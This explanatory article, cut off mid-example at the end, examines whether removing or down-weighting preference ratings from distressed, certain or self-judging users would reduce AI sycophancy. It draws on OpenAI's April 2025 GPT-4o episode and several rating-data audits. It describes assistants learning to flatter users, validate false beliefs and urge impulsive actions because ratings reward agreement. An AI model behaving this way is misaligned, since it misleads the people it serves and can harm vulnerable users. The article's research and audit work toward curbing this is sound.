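# Filtering preference data from emotionally charged and opinion-laden conversations

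## What is filtered, and why

Filtering preference data from emotionally charged and opinion-laden conversations is a proposed remedy for AI assistants' tendency to agree with users even when the users are wrong. Companies train assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude partly on people's ratings of their answers, and some people rate an answer higher because it takes their side. The proposal rests on a suspicion that people do this most when they are distressed, hold a strong belief, or have just judged themselves or their work. Before training, a developer can search the stored ratings for such conversations and either delete those ratings or give them less influence (down-weighting).

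No published experiment appears to have removed ratings according to the user's state, retrained an assistant, and measured how readily it agrees with users. The case for the filter therefore depends on indirect evidence and on some understanding of how developers use ratings.

### How a rating becomes a training signal

An assistant begins as a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard training sequence. The developer first trains the model on a huge body of arbitrary text, then on example instructions paired with good responses (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), and then on preference data. Preference data record which answer a person preferred, or whether they rated an answer up or down.

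In the simplest case a person sees two answers to the same message and picks one. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, a separate model that takes in a conversation and a candidate answer and returns a score. Write r(x, a) for the score of answer a in conversation x. Under the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model from statistics, the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b is

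P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, a) − r(x, b)])).

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a lead of two points to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If people pick the more agreeable answer in nine out of ten similar comparisons, the scores end up about 2.2 points apart. The formula doesn't include the reason for a choice, so choosing an answer for its clarity counts the same as choosing it for its flattery.

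Developers then train the assistant on the scores. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, described this process in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the assistant directly on the preferred and rejected answers. DPO still has an implicit reward, which Blank, Ying and colleagues write as β ln(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)) in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). This is the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the trained model and its probability under a reference model, multiplied by a constant β that sets the strength of the update. Developers can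 filter the ratings before using either method.

A thumbs-up gives less information than a comparison because it doesn't show how the same user would have rated a different answer. Developers can also build comparisons from users' follow-up messages. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to search 148,715 multi-turn ChatGPT conversations for signs of satisfaction, such as thanks or praise, and of dissatisfaction, such as complaints or requests for revision. About 12.8% of the conversations contained at least one such sign. In one version of the dataset, an answer that drew a complaint was labelled as rejected, and GPT-4 wrote a preferred answer to fit a summary of what the user seemed to want. If a user responded to a sound correction with irritation, this procedure could label the correction as rejected.

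### Agreement bias

Agreement bias is a tendency to endorse what the user says when it does not deserve endorsement. Most papers call it sycophancy, and many measure it as any agreement, which is too broad because an assistant should agree with a user who is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) limits the failure to inappropriate agreement, which means validating a claim, a preference or a self-assessment when the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. An answer can fail this way by omitting an objection it should have raised. The opposite error is inappropriate pushback, which means strongly challenging a valid claim. Attempts to reduce agreement bias can easily increase inappropriate pushback.

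Three invented conversations show how a rating might reward the failure. In the first, a woman writes late at night that her sister forgot her birthday, that she has been crying for an hour, and that she is about to tell the whole family she is cutting her sister off. Two answers both rightly offer sympathy. One adds that the sister has shown what she really thinks, so cutting her off is self-respect. The other points out that a forgotten date has many possible explanations and suggests that the woman sleep before she writes to anyone. She picks the first answer because it endorses a conclusion that she has little evidence for.

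Another example is a man who is certain that a new cycle lane put three shops on his street out of business, and says only a fool could deny it. The model could agree and say that the timing leaves no doubt. It would do better to acknowledge that the timing fits, then ask how many shops closed over the same months on streets without a cycle lane. The man gives this better answer a thumbs-down because he thinks it dodges the point.

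In the last example, a student pastes in her first short story and says it is the best thing she has ever written and is ready for a literary magazine. She prefers the answer that says editors would be lucky to have it over the one that praises her dialogue and explains that the ending depends on a coincidence.

A reward model can learn from records like these that endorsement scores well. It could also learn this from sound ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset full of valid claims may reward validation for the right reason and still teach a model a broader association between agreeing with the user and being rewarded. This matters for the filter because it would keep ratings from calm and accurate users.

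### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has said that user ratings probably contributed to an episode of agreement bias in GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. An update released over 24 and 25 April 2025 made the model flatter people and, by OpenAI's description, validate doubts, fuel anger, urge impulsive actions and reinforce negative emotions. By 27 April, OpenAI saw that the behaviour was not what it had intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day, a process that took about 24 hours.

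OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them, and the relative weights affect the result. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback, which can favour more agreeable responses, had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

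That can happen even if neither signal's scores change. Suppose, hypothetically, that the primary signal scores a frank answer one point above an agreeing answer, while the user-feedback signal scores the agreeing answer two points above the frank one. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the frank answer leads by 0.4. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the agreeing answer leads by 0.2, and training starts to favor it. OpenAI gave no weights or formula in its account, so the real arithmetic may have been quite different.

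The checks before release did not stop the update. OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of its deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. The company also ran an A/B test with a small number of users, tracking measures such as thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Those users seemed to like the model, and OpenAI decided to launch it, which the company later called the wrong decision. If users tend to rate agreement highly, a model trained to please them should do well on a test that uses the same kind of rating.

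OpenAI's account of the episode does not support the conclusion that emotional conversations corrupted the reward. The company called its diagnosis an early assessment. It listed several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and user feedback, each of which had looked beneficial alone but "may have played a part" in combination. It published no test that isolated the thumbs signal, and it did not identify the conversations that supplied the harmful ratings. The emotional harms it described were in the model's answers, but the ratings that contributed to them could have come from requests for recipes and code.

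It is even a little unclear whether thumbs feedback was a new signal. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it already used this feedback to shape its models, and blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Later that year OpenAI wrote that it had "changed how we use feedback", but did not explain the change in that passage. None of these statements mentions a filter on emotional or opinionated conversations.

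Studies also disagree about how much agreement bias comes from preference training in general. Yang and colleagues tested three openly documented models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) on three benchmarks after each stage of training. After SFT, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. But Blank and colleagues measured how often OLMo 3 abandons a correct answer once the user objects, and found that the rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO.

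Neither result is strong evidence about thumbs ratings, because ordinary users' moods had no direct part in choosing the preferred answers. According to Blank and colleagues, other models wrote the answers in the OLMo 3 data, and the preferred ones came either from a fixed rule that favoured a larger model over a smaller one or from a GPT judge. The official Tülu 3 data also relied on a GPT judge. The two studies do show that filtering ratings cannot remove a habit the model acquired in SFT.

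### Context filters and response filters

A context filter selects ratings by what the user said or felt, while a response filter selects them by what the assistant's answer did. In the cycle lane example, a context filter would flag the man's conversation for its certainty and its insult, and would remove his rating even if he had preferred the frank answer. A response filter would act on his rating only if he had preferred the answer that agreed with him.

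The response filter has to judge whether the agreement was deserved, which in his case requires knowing something about why the shops closed. A context filter only has to assess the user, but it discards good ratings along with bad ones, including any information they contained about clarity, tact or usefulness.

Most published tests concern response filters or similar methods, and their results may not apply to filtering by users' emotional state. For example, Blank and colleagues used a probe (a detector that works on a model's internal activity) to trace sycophantic agreement to individual preference pairs, then removed up to 60,000 of them. This had only a weak effect on agreement, apparently because the signal was spread thinly across the dataset. The result suggests that removing a small set of examples may not fix sycophancy, but the study did not test removing real users' ratings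 because the users were upset.

A single pipeline can select both by conversation and by answer. Shi and colleagues used an automatic moderation tool to drop some conversations, though for harmful content rather than emotion. They also discarded pairs written by the smaller models when the preferred answer did not fit the user's summarised wishes. This second step selects answers that comply with the user, so when the user wanted agreement, it would keep the pairs that a filter against agreement bias should remove.

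A context filter rests on the assumption that ratings from the flagged conversations are less trustworthy than the rest. If users favour undeserved agreement just as often when they are calm, removing the emotional conversations shrinks the dataset without reducing the bias.

Developers can check this before training. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check in *Who's in Charge?*, using more than 500,000 interactions from the feedback data of Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They flagged those with moderate or severe "disempowerment potential", meaning a risk that the conversation would distort the user's beliefs or lead them to hand over value judgements or personal decisions to the assistant. The flagged interactions had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. Approval was also above the baseline when the transcript showed that a user had adopted a false belief.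 It was well below the baseline when users had acted on the assistant's words or adopted its judgements in ways that did not fit their own values, and users often expressed regret in those transcripts. People seem able to mark down advice they have come to regret, but they have no reason to mark down a false claim they still believe.

This is suggestive but doesn't establish the assumption. The flag depends partly on what the assistant did, not only on the user's state. The ratings also covered whole conversations with no alternative answer to compare, so a high approval rate could mean that users rewarded bad answers or that they received answers they had good reason to like. A better test would use comparisons between two answers, have independent judges decide which was better, and count how often users chose the worse one in flagged and unflagged conversations. Rates of 30% in flagged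 conversations and 10% in unflagged ones would support the filter, but rates of 30% and 28% would provide almost no support. Audits of rating datasets have begun to supply part of this comparison, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a stronger preference for validating answers where users seemed less open to disagreement.

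## Checking whether the ratings favour agreement, and where

Before deleting any ratings, a developer can measure whether they favour agreement. The developer draws a random sample of comparisons, and a grader, either a person or another model, scores how far each answer goes along with the user, ideally without knowing which answer won. The agreeability gap is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less. If the preferred answer agrees more in 30 comparisons out of 100, agrees less in 20 and ties in 50, the gap is 10 percentage points.

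A positive gap alone doesn't justify a filter, because it could come entirely from users who were right. The grader also has to judge whether the user's claims deserved agreement and label whatever user state the filter would look for, such as distress or certainty.

Three published audits partly address whether ratings favour agreement and where, and all three used comparison data. A developer who has only thumbs ratings needs a rougher check, such as whether answers that agree with doubtful claims get more thumbs-up than answers that challenge equally doubtful ones.

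### Belief-matching in HH-RLHF

The earliest of the three, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), came from Anthropic. It analysed HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers chose between pairs of answers. The team drew 15,000 pairs at random from its helpfulness portion and had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or less assertive. Two of the features recorded whether an answer matched the user's stated or implied beliefs, biases and preferences.

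They used these features to predict the crowdworkers' choices with a logistic regression. It has the same shape as the Bradley–Terry formula, except that the difference in score is now a weighted sum of features:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃])).

Here φᵢ is +1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if answer B has more, and 0 if they are equal, and αᵢ is the weight the regression estimates for that feature. The Bayesian regression started from the assumption that each weight was probably close to zero and equally likely to be positive or negative. Updating this assumption with the recorded choices gave a range of plausible values for each weight.

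The features are all fitted together because an answer that takes the user's side may also be friendlier or clearer, and a simple count would attribute the effect of those qualities to agreement. The fitted model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs not used for fitting. A preference model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, reached about 72%, so the 23 features seem to capture much of what a reward model can learn from these crowdworkers' choices.

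No single feature had a large effect. Each changed an answer's chance of winning by at most about six percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.24. When Sharma and colleagues varied the analysis, belief-matching was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest. Truthful answers were also more likely to win.

These crowdworkers tended to like answers that took the user's side, even with truthfulness held equal. The regression doesn't show whether they liked such answers more when the user was wrong, because it adds each feature's effect separately and has no term for matching a false belief. It also has no term for the user's mood.

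In a separate test, Sharma and colleagues paired answers that corrected a user's mistaken belief with persuasive, well-written answers that confirmed it. People and preference models tended to prefer the truthful answer, but not reliably. The team also used the preference model behind Claude 2 to pick the best of many candidate answers. Its picks were more truthful when it was also shown a dialogue in which the user explicitly asks for the truth. Training an assistant harder against this preference model without that dialogue increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others. A developer who audits only the ratings could miss effects like these, so it is worth running the same comparisons through the finished reward model too.

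### Comfort and indirectness in advice conversations

People asking for personal advice are closer to the users the filter would target. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied what they call social sycophancy, in which an assistant excessively protects the image users want to have of themselves. They used GPT-4o to check each answer for three habits: validation (endorsing the user's feelings or perspective), indirectness (giving hedged suggestions instead of clear guidance) and framing (accepting the premise of the user's question without probing it).

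They compared how often these habits appeared in preferred and rejected answers. One sample held pairs of answers to 1,445 advice queries from the preference datasets LMSys, UltraFeedback and PRISM, and the other held 10,000 random pairs from HH-RLHF.

| Habit | Advice: preferred | Advice: rejected | HH-RLHF: preferred | HH-RLHF: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
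| Indirectness | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| Framing | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

The differences in validation and indirectness were statistically significant in both samples. The difference in framing was not significant in either.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that preference training rewards social sycophancy, which seems fair given their definition but supports a filter less strongly than it sounds. A person who has just lost a job may need reassurance, and hedging is often polite. Cheng and colleagues stress that the right amount of either depends on the context. Of the three habits, accepting a faulty premise comes closest to inappropriate agreement, and the preferred answers were no worse on it than the rejected ones. Many of the premises may have been sound, which would hide a preference for accepting the bad ones. Still, these ratings are clearer evidence that people prefer a comforting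 manner than that they prefer being told they are right.

The difference in validation was five points among advice queries and one point in HH-RLHF, but these figures are hard to compare. GPT-4o found validation in only about one in twenty HH-RLHF answers, so there was little room for a difference to appear. The two samples also had different raters and different pairs of answers.

### Separating deserved agreement from undeserved

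Neither of these audits recorded whether the user was right, but one by Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta did. Theirs is the most useful audit so far for anyone considering a filter. They took up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and kept the 41,783 in which the user made at least one claim.

The datasets differ in who did the rating. In Chatbot Arena (12,759 examples), users of an open website vote between two answers, usually from different models. In HH-RLHF (18,060), crowdworkers pick the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. In Community Alignment (10,964), annotators in five countries choose among four answers, for a project designed to study diverse values. The team split each four-way choice into pairs, which gave 32,891 comparisons.

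A language model graded every answer on a seven-step scale of agreement, from strong challenge to explicit validation. It also flagged inappropriate agreement and inappropriate pushback. The first three columns below give the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more than the other, equally, or less. Each gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the preferred answers and the alternatives.

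| Dataset | More | Equal | Less | Agreeability gap | Inappropriate-agreement gap | Inappropriate-pushback gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +2.3 | −2.5 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +2.0 | −4.1 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +0.1 | −0.7 |

People modestly preferred agreement. Excluding ties, the more agreeing answer won about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. If the answers differed in nothing else, the Bradley–Terry formula would put the more agreeing answer ahead by about 0.36 points in the first two datasets and 0.1 in the third. A nine-in-ten preference would produce a lead of 2.2 points, but leads this small can still shift an assistant because training repeatedly pushes towards higher scores. Regrading with two other models changed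 the gaps somewhat, but all of them remained positive.

Most of this preference disappears when only undeserved agreement is counted. In Chatbot Arena, only the preferred answer showed such agreement in 10.9% of comparisons, and only the rejected answer did in 8.8%. In Community Alignment, the figures were 6.6% and 6.5%.

In the pushback column for Chatbot Arena, only the rejected answer wrongly challenged the user in 6.3% of comparisons, and only the preferred answer did in 2.2%. Those voters leaned against wrongful pushback about twice as strongly as they leaned towards undeserved agreement. So some of the agreeability gap probably comes from people marking down answers that contradicted them without good reason. An assistant ought to learn not to do that, and deleting the ratings removes evidence it could learn from.

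### Claims that users made without inviting disagreement

Averages over a whole dataset could hide a serious problem in the emotional conversations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also labelled each user's openness, the closest measure in these audits to the state the filter would look for. Users with low openness signal that they want validation, are defensive or emotionally charged, or treat the matter as settled. The next table gives the agreeability gap by openness and by claim validity. Contested claims have real evidence on both sides, unsupported claims lack evidence, and unverifiable claims concern the user's own experience.

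| User's claim | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, low openness | +21.8 | +19.3 | +8.6 |
| Valid, high openness | +13.4 | +13.9 | +3.2 |
| Contested, low openness | +18.8 | +19.5 | +6.2 |
| Contested, medium openness | +6.0 | +11.7 | +11.6 |
| Invalid, high openness | −3.5 | +6.7 | +4.1 |
| Unsupported, high openness | +13.8 | +9.3 | −2.0 |
| Unverifiable, low openness | +17.2 | +5.6 | −1.4 |
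| Unverifiable, high openness | +5.3 | +8.4 | −0.9 |

The stronger preference for agreement at low openness fits the proposal for a filter, but some of the largest gaps are among low-openness users whose claims were valid. For example, a man might write furiously that the new bus timetable has left his street with no service after eight, and that anyone who calls this an improvement is an idiot. He is right about the timetable. One answer confirms this and helps him draft a complaint, while the other suggests that he may have overlooked a route. He rightly prefers the first, but a filter that reacts to his tone would discard his rating, even though it is good training data.

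Anger doesn't make his rating less reliable here, and the table gives little reason to think it generally would. For valid claims, the gap was five to eight points larger at low openness than at high openness in every dataset. For unverifiable claims, it was 12 points larger in Chatbot Arena, slightly smaller in HH-RLHF and almost the same in Community Alignment.

The filter's best support comes from Chatbot Arena, where voters who made an invalid claim but welcomed criticism slightly preferred the answer that challenged them more. Voters who made an invalid claim about morality or relationships, however open they were to criticism, preferred the more agreeing answer by 23.4 points, a larger gap than any in the table above. For the same kind of claim, the gap was only 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

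One explanation is that Chatbot Arena users had a stake in the conversation. Someone who has just described a real fight with their brother may want an ally more than a crowdworker playing that role does. If so, Chatbot Arena is the better guide to a company's own thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and the averages understate the problem for companies. But the datasets also differ in their answers, topics and instructions, so this is a guess.

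The labels are also coarse, because each conversation took the validity label of its weakest claim, and conversations contained more than two claims on average. Some ratings in an invalid group therefore come from users who were mostly right.

The agreeability gap also didn't vary consistently with the potential harm of wrongly agreeing. As the potential harm rose from low to high, the gap grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena, shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF, and stayed close to zero in Community Alignment.

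### Claims about the user's own character and work

The subject of the claim also matters, and the evidence on this counts against one part of the proposal. These are the agreeability gaps for selected kinds of claim in the same study.

| User's claim | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's actions or work | +11.5 | +15.1 | +3.1 |
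| Contested, factual | +7.8 | +9.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's actions or work | +7.9 | +8.6 | −1.5 |
| Unsupported, about the user's self-perception | too few | too few | −7.7 |

Under the proposal, a developer would drop ratings from conversations in which users judge themselves. In Community Alignment, annotators who saw an unsupported self-assessment preferred the less agreeing answer more often than the more agreeing one, by 7.7 points. For example, if a user claims to be the most gifted person in their department, the preferred answer might ask what makes them think so. Such ratings train a reward model to score flattery lower, so removing them may make the assistant more likely to flatter.

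The American annotators in Community Alignment showed the same preference more strongly on contested self-assessments, with a gap of −14.2 points. On unverifiable self-assessments, which were far more common, the gap was almost exactly zero. These annotators seem to have marked reassurance down when the user's view of themselves was open to dispute, rather than disliking it in general.

Comparing whole datasets also weakens the case for the filter. Self-perception came up in 37% of the Community Alignment examples, against 13% in HH-RLHF and 10% in Chatbot Arena. Community Alignment also had the most moral and interpersonal claims, yet it showed the smallest preference for agreement. This may be due more to the raters than to the material, because Community Alignment recruited annotators for a study of values, and they may have judged answers more carefully than a person who had asked for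 help would. A developer can't assume that its own users would be as careful.

All these figures for small groups need caution. Each comparison adds +1, 0 or −1 to the count, so when half of the comparisons are ties, the standard error of the gap is roughly the square root of 0.5/N, where N is the number of comparisons. With 100 comparisons, the 95% margin of error is about 14 points either way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues reported groups with more than 100 comparisons, so a gap of −7.7 could have the wrong sign if its group was near that minimum. The American figure of −14.2 comes from 267 comparisons, but only about 89 choices, because each choice among four answers yields three pairs, which aren't independent.

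A company with millions of ratings can get a much smaller margin of error. With 2,000 comparisons in a group, the margin falls to about three points, and the margin for the difference between two such groups is four to five points. That is precise enough to show whether low-openness users with invalid claims reward agreement more than open users with equally invalid claims, which the filter depends on. The developer should test this separately for factual, moral and self-assessing conversations, since a filter might be justified for one of them and harmful for another.

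### How much agreement bias preference training adds

Even a large gap in the ratings would matter little if the assistant had learned to agree before anyone rated its answers. Yang and colleagues recorded scores for three open models after each training stage, and these show how far that had happened.

Their three benchmarks measure different things. SycEval measures how often a model gives up a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question in response to increasingly forceful objections. The Perez benchmark measures how often a model, given a description of a user's background and beliefs, chooses the user's position over an alternative. The last score averages four measures from the benchmark of Cheng and colleagues, covering validation, indirectness and framing. Each cell below gives the score after SFT and then after preference training.

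| Benchmark | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Perez | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| ELEPHANT | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Three of the four increases were in OLMo 3, whose scores went up on every benchmark. On SycEval, preference training made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 each more than five points better at keeping correct answers. SFT had a much larger effect than preference training on the ELEPHANT measures, raising the models' scores from between 41% and 53% to between 74% and 84%.

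On the Perez benchmark, Tülu 3's score after SFT was already 92% of its score after preference training, but that figure slightly overstates SFT's role. A model that agreed and disagreed with users equally often would score 50%, so it makes more sense to measure from there. Tülu 3 scored 34.8 points above that level after SFT and 42 points above it after preference training. By this measure, SFT and earlier training account for about 83% of the excess, and preference training accounts for the remaining 17%, a smaller but not negligible share.

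Yang and colleagues also looked at the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that separates answers agreeing with the user's opinion from answers that don't, and confirmed that pushing the model along it can change how sycophantic its answers are. They then measured how strongly samples of training data activated this direction. On average, SFT data and preference data scored about the same in SmolLM3, preference data scored somewhat higher in OLMo 3, and SFT data scored higher in Tülu 3. But the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many examples in SFT as in preference training, and the four highest-scoring datasets for each model were SFT datasets.

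This comparison of averages isn't ideal for judging preference data, because preference training learns from the difference between the preferred answer and the rejected one. A dataset in which both are equally fawning would have a high average score but teach a model little about fawning. A better test is whether preferred answers score higher for fawning than rejected ones. They did in all three models, which fits the modest positive gaps in the audits of human ratings.

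The larger problem is that the preference data for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 came largely from machines. Yang and colleagues therefore couldn't use these two models to measure the separate bias that arises when upset users reward answers for taking their side.

Human preferences may also have influenced the models earlier than the stage-by-stage scores suggest. Leading commercial models wrote a sizeable part of the SFT data, and those models had been through preference training, so some of the agreement that looks like a product of SFT could have started with people's ratings. Yang and colleagues raised this possibility and, as a first check, scored the Stanford Human Preferences data. It activated the sycophancy direction less than the SFT and preference data of all three models did. This is mild evidence against human ratings as the source, but it doesn't show what the commercial models learned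 from the ratings used to train them.

A developer can run its own agreement tests on the assistant after SFT and again after preference training, without settling the general question. If the earlier version already endorses bad claims as often as the finished one, filtering the ratings would remove little added bias, and the SFT data need attention first. If the rate jumps after training on user ratings, the ratings are a much more likely cause.

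### Judges' instructions and user profiles

Agreement bias can also enter without any user ratings. Many developers have an AI judge score answers during training, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the effect of telling the judge to stress a pleasant-sounding value. They picked 20 values likely to cause trouble, such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude write a scoring guide for each. The guide for supportiveness penalised answers that challenge the user's position. They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, under each guide and under one that favoured the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% under the guides that stressed the value and 36.9% under their opposites. Among 20 values picked at random, some raised the rate and others lowered it, so the danger comes from particular instructions.

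The same team found a larger effect after training. In all 14 models tested, inappropriate agreement rose when a one-paragraph profile of the user came directly before the user's message. The rise averaged 7 points, ranging from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. Even with no profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages that were closed to disagreement, against 14% of those that invited it. Assistants evidently agree inappropriately more often with users who don't want to be contradicted, but this test can't show how much of that they learned from ratings.

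## Deciding which conversations to flag

"Distress", "strong belief" and "self-assessment" are too vague to filter on, because two people given only those words would flag different conversations. No published scheme appears to define all three for this purpose, so any definitions are proposals. The labels Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote for their audit provide many of the parts.

A few rules help with all three. Labellers should read only the user's messages up to the rated answer. If they see that the user became angry after the answer, the label will partly reflect what the assistant did. The user must be speaking for themselves, and the answer must take a position on whatever the feeling, belief or judgement is about.

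If this last rule covered only conversations in which an honest answer would upset the user, labellers would have to work out whether the user is right before they could decide whether the user is distressed.

### Distress

A user counts as distressed if they express a painful feeling they have now, such as grief, fear, shame or anger, about something the answer must take a position on. The woman whose sister forgot her birthday is a clear case, because she wants the assistant to judge her sister.

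Suppose a man mentions that his mother died in March, says he wants to make her lentil soup on Sunday, and asks how long lentils take to cook. His grief is real, and a decent answer might acknowledge it, but the cooking time doesn't depend on it. This is a near miss, and a labeller who flags every message containing "died" would discard a usable rating of cooking instructions.

The decision is harder if he describes how his mother made the soup and asks whether that was the right way. The topic is still cooking, but the assistant now has to judge something he associates with her. Labellers should flag this conversation, whether or not her method was sound.

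### Strong belief

A strong belief is a disputable claim that the user asserts as their own and treats as settled. The man who said only a fool could deny that the cycle lane closed three shops clearly holds one. So does a user who opens with "I am completely sure my approach to this is the right one", a phrasing from *SyPS* (2026), which measures how much the wording of a prompt affects models' sycophancy. Saying "I think" isn't enough, because people put it in front of almost anything.

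A conversation can look opinion-laden only because the user has quoted someone else's opinion. For example, a student might paste in a columnist's line that only a fool could deny the harm done by rent control, and ask for help discussing it in an essay. The certainty and the insult are the columnist's, and the student may disagree.

A student's request for a persuasive essay on banning homework, "which should obviously happen", is harder to classify. She states her own opinion, but she has asked for a one-sided essay and should get one whatever she believes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues exclude text written on the user's behalf from their definition of endorsement, because the model isn't speaking as itself. But they also say that a model can agree silently by drafting a document that exaggerates the user's qualifications, so the boundary is unclear. A workable rule is to leave the essay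 request unflagged and to flag the conversation if she also asks whether her argument is right.

### Self-assessment

The last conversations to flag are those in which the answer has to accept, qualify or reject a judgement of the user's own character, ability or work. An example is a student saying that her short story is ready for a literary magazine.

"I'm bad at maths, so please explain compound interest slowly" doesn't need a flag, even though it resembles messages that do. The assistant can adjust its explanation without deciding whether the user really is bad at maths. But if the user writes "I'm bad at maths, so there's no point in my applying for the nursing course, is there?", the conversation should be flagged because the user is basing the decision to apply on the same remark, even though they may have said it just as casually.

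The nursing example also shows that an answer can flatter a user by disagreeing with her. She believes she is bad at maths, so the flattering answer contradicts her, perhaps without evidence. A grader that scores only agreement would count that answer as pushback. Labellers should therefore record whether users are praising or belittling themselves. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use one category for both inflated and diminished self-beliefs, and keep it separate from claims about the user's plans and work. Developers should do the same, because raters in one of the study's datasets tended to mark down agreement with unsupported self-assessments.

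### Validity, openness and the cost of a mistake

These flags don't record whether the user is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues label that separately, and a developer could adopt most of their procedure unchanged.

The labeller starts by splitting the message into claims. In one example, a tenant writes that the landlord ignored black mould for six months, that the tenant's daughter developed breathing problems, and that the tenant will use several accounts to wreck the landlord's ratings. An assistant should sympathise with the grievance but resist the plan, and a single label for the whole message would not distinguish between them.

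The labeller then gives each claim one of seven validity labels, with a written reason. The examples in this table come from the paper, except the one for value-based claims.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Accurate and well supported | The Earth orbits the Sun |
| Partially valid | Some truth, but missing an important qualification | Cutting all carbs is the healthiest diet |
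| Invalid | Evidence refutes it | The Great Wall is visible from space |
| Unsupported | Evidence could settle it, but none backs it up | Turmeric cures arthritis |
| Contested | Real evidence on both sides | Remote work is more productive |
| Religious or value-based | Rests on faith or values, so evidence is the wrong test | Eating animals is wrong |
| Unverifiable | Concerns the user's own experience | My boss yelled at me today |

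Unverifiable claims need a second label, either "grounded" or "distorted". A grounded claim seems to come from something that happened. A distorted claim has features that would concern a mental health professional, such as a belief that large groups are coordinating against the user. "Grounded" is the default, and labellers shouldn't choose "distorted" merely because a claim is unusual, stigmatised or hard to prove.

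That instruction is sensible but difficult to follow. In another of their examples, five doctors have called a user healthy, and the user insists that they are all incompetent or hiding something. Bhattacharjee and colleagues treat this as "distorted". But some people with rare illnesses do see several doctors before one finds the cause, so a careful labeller could easily choose "grounded".

The user's openness to disagreement comes next. It can be low, as already described, medium or high. Openness is medium when the user gives mixed signals, such as asking for feedback and then arguing with it, and high when the user invites criticism, reflects on their own view or leaves the question open.

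The definition of low openness includes being "emotionally charged", so a user can fit both the low and high labels. For example, a man in tears who writes "tell me honestly if I was the one in the wrong" is emotionally charged but invites criticism. It would be better to judge openness only by how the user treats disagreement and to use the distress label for signs of distress, although results for the original low-openness label would then apply less exactly to the new one.

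Finally, the labeller rates the seriousness of two possible mistakes as low, medium or high. The first is agreeing with a user who is wrong, which is rated high if it could plausibly endanger someone's health, lose them a lot of money or reinforce a delusion. The second is challenging a user who is right, which usually just wastes time but can be serious if it talks someone out of a correct medical decision. Labellers should consider the particular user, including any signs of vulnerability, without assuming the worst.

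Wrongly agreeing with a user and wrongly objecting can both do serious harm in the same conversation. If a man is sure that his new tablets are causing his rash and wants to stop taking them, wrongly agreeing might leave an illness untreated, and wrongly objecting might keep him on a drug he is allergic to.

### One message on every axis

Suppose the man whose mother died sends this message instead: "Mum died in March and I'm making her bean stew on Sunday. She always put dried kidney beans straight in the slow cooker on low. It's perfectly safe, so don't start on about boiling them. I'm a hopeless cook. How long do they need?"

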